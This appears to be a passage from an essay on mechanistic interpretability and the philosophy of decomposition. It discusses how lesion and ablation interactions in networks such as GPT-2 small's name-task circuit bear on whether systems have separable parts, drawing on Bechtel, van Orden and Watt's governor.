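Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The interaction between a head and the routes around it is limited by how far the experimenter changes each and how curved the rest of the network's response is. In GPT-2 small, they ranked the heads by the effect of removing them and again by the effect of restoring them. The rankings correlated at 0.92 when the replacement values came from a prompt with the names swapped, but at only 0.51 when they came from a prompt with three different names. Researchers who use very similar prompts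 may therefore see little interaction even when the network has a lot of it.

### Does interaction count against decomposition?

Bechtel discusses researchers who take strong interaction as evidence that a system has no separable functions. Guy van Orden and his colleagues cited the brain's dense feedback to argue that cognition works as a whole, and objected to using double dissociations to divide it up. Tim van Gelder contrasted systems whose parts have separate tasks with James Watt's governor for steam engines, where everything affects everything else at once. *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises a related difficulty for near-decomposability. When effects are nonlinear, it is doubtful that anyone can disentangle the influences of connected subsystems.

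The governor has weighted arms that spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage begins to close the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. Bechtel replies that the governor has parts with separate tasks. The arms turn speed into an angle, the linkage passes the angle on, and the valve controls the steam. Removing any of them would stop the regulation, so the interaction between any two is as strong as in the AND system, but an engineer can easily say what each part does.

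In *The compatibility of complex systems and reduction* (2001), Bechtel argues that identifying a system's parts provides the foundation for studying their dynamics. He also objects that van Orden considered only two extremes, fully isolated streams of processing and a system in which everything depends on everything. In one intermediate case, Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto trained three small networks alongside a fourth that chose among them. One of the three learned to identify letters and another learned to locate them, although nobody had assigned them these tasks.

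A strong interaction may also disappear when researchers choose different parts. Suppose two neurons have activations x = 3 and y = 1, and the output is their product. Removing either neuron reduces the output from 3 to 0, so the interaction is +3. But the product xy also equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. If the experimenter instead treats the sum and the difference of the activations as the parts, the sum contributes 4 and the difference −1, whether or not the other is removed. The interaction is then zero in the same network, which makes these two directions better parts than the two neurons.

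Bechtel's side has the stronger argument. A division of labour should produce strong interactions, because a chain of specialized parts fails when any part is removed. Strong interactions are therefore about as likely in a decomposable system as in a holistic one, so observing them is little evidence for either. The yeast genes and the name-task circuit both have strong interactions and functions that researchers can describe.

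This position is not testable as it stands, because anyone who fails to find separable functions can always say that better parts remain to be discovered. Researchers could make it testable by using single and double removals to describe the parts and their organization, then predicting what happens when three or four parts are missing. The yeast formula is encouraging because it replaces 32 possible terms with six. The case for strong integration would be much better if every larger group needed its own new term under every reasonable choice of parts.

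Vaidvanathan and colleagues suspect that some networks may be difficult in this way. They could interpret the interactions in GPT-2's circuit partly because earlier work had found groups of heads with distinct functions. They warn that when a function is diffuse, interactions mix many contributions and become hard to interpret.

### What removal leaves open

Even the results of all 2^n removals may not reveal how the parts influence each other. Suppose that in one system, part A sends a signal to part B, which produces the answer only if it receives the signal. In another system, A and B never communicate, and a third part, which is never removed, produces the answer only if it receives signals from both. Both systems score 1 when A and B are present and 0 otherwise. They therefore have the same single losses, interaction and Shapley values, but A influences B only in the first system.

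An experimenter can tell the two systems apart by changing A slightly, within its normal operating range, and recording B. B's activity changes only in the first system. Fakhar and Hilgetag suggest a more systematic version, in which researchers repeat the whole lesion analysis with each neuron's activity as the outcome instead of the game score. This would show which neurons affect which, but still only in damaged networks.

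The lesions drew attention to the loop and the input in the Space Invaders network, but Fakhar and Hilgetag had to look at the wiring and the activity over time to see why losing both was harmless. They observed that the input to neuron 0 tended to be high when the input to a competing neuron was low. Without the loop, neuron 0 therefore took over at those moments.

The activity of two recorded neurons may rise and fall together because a third drives both, so a correlation does not establish that either influences the other. In an artificial network, researchers can determine whether one head influences another by changing only the signal sent between them. The positive interactions between the heads that detect a repeated name and the heads that steer the name movers are consistent with a chain, in which the first group acts through the second, but also with two separate inputs to the name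 movers. Changing the signal between the two groups would distinguish these possibilities.
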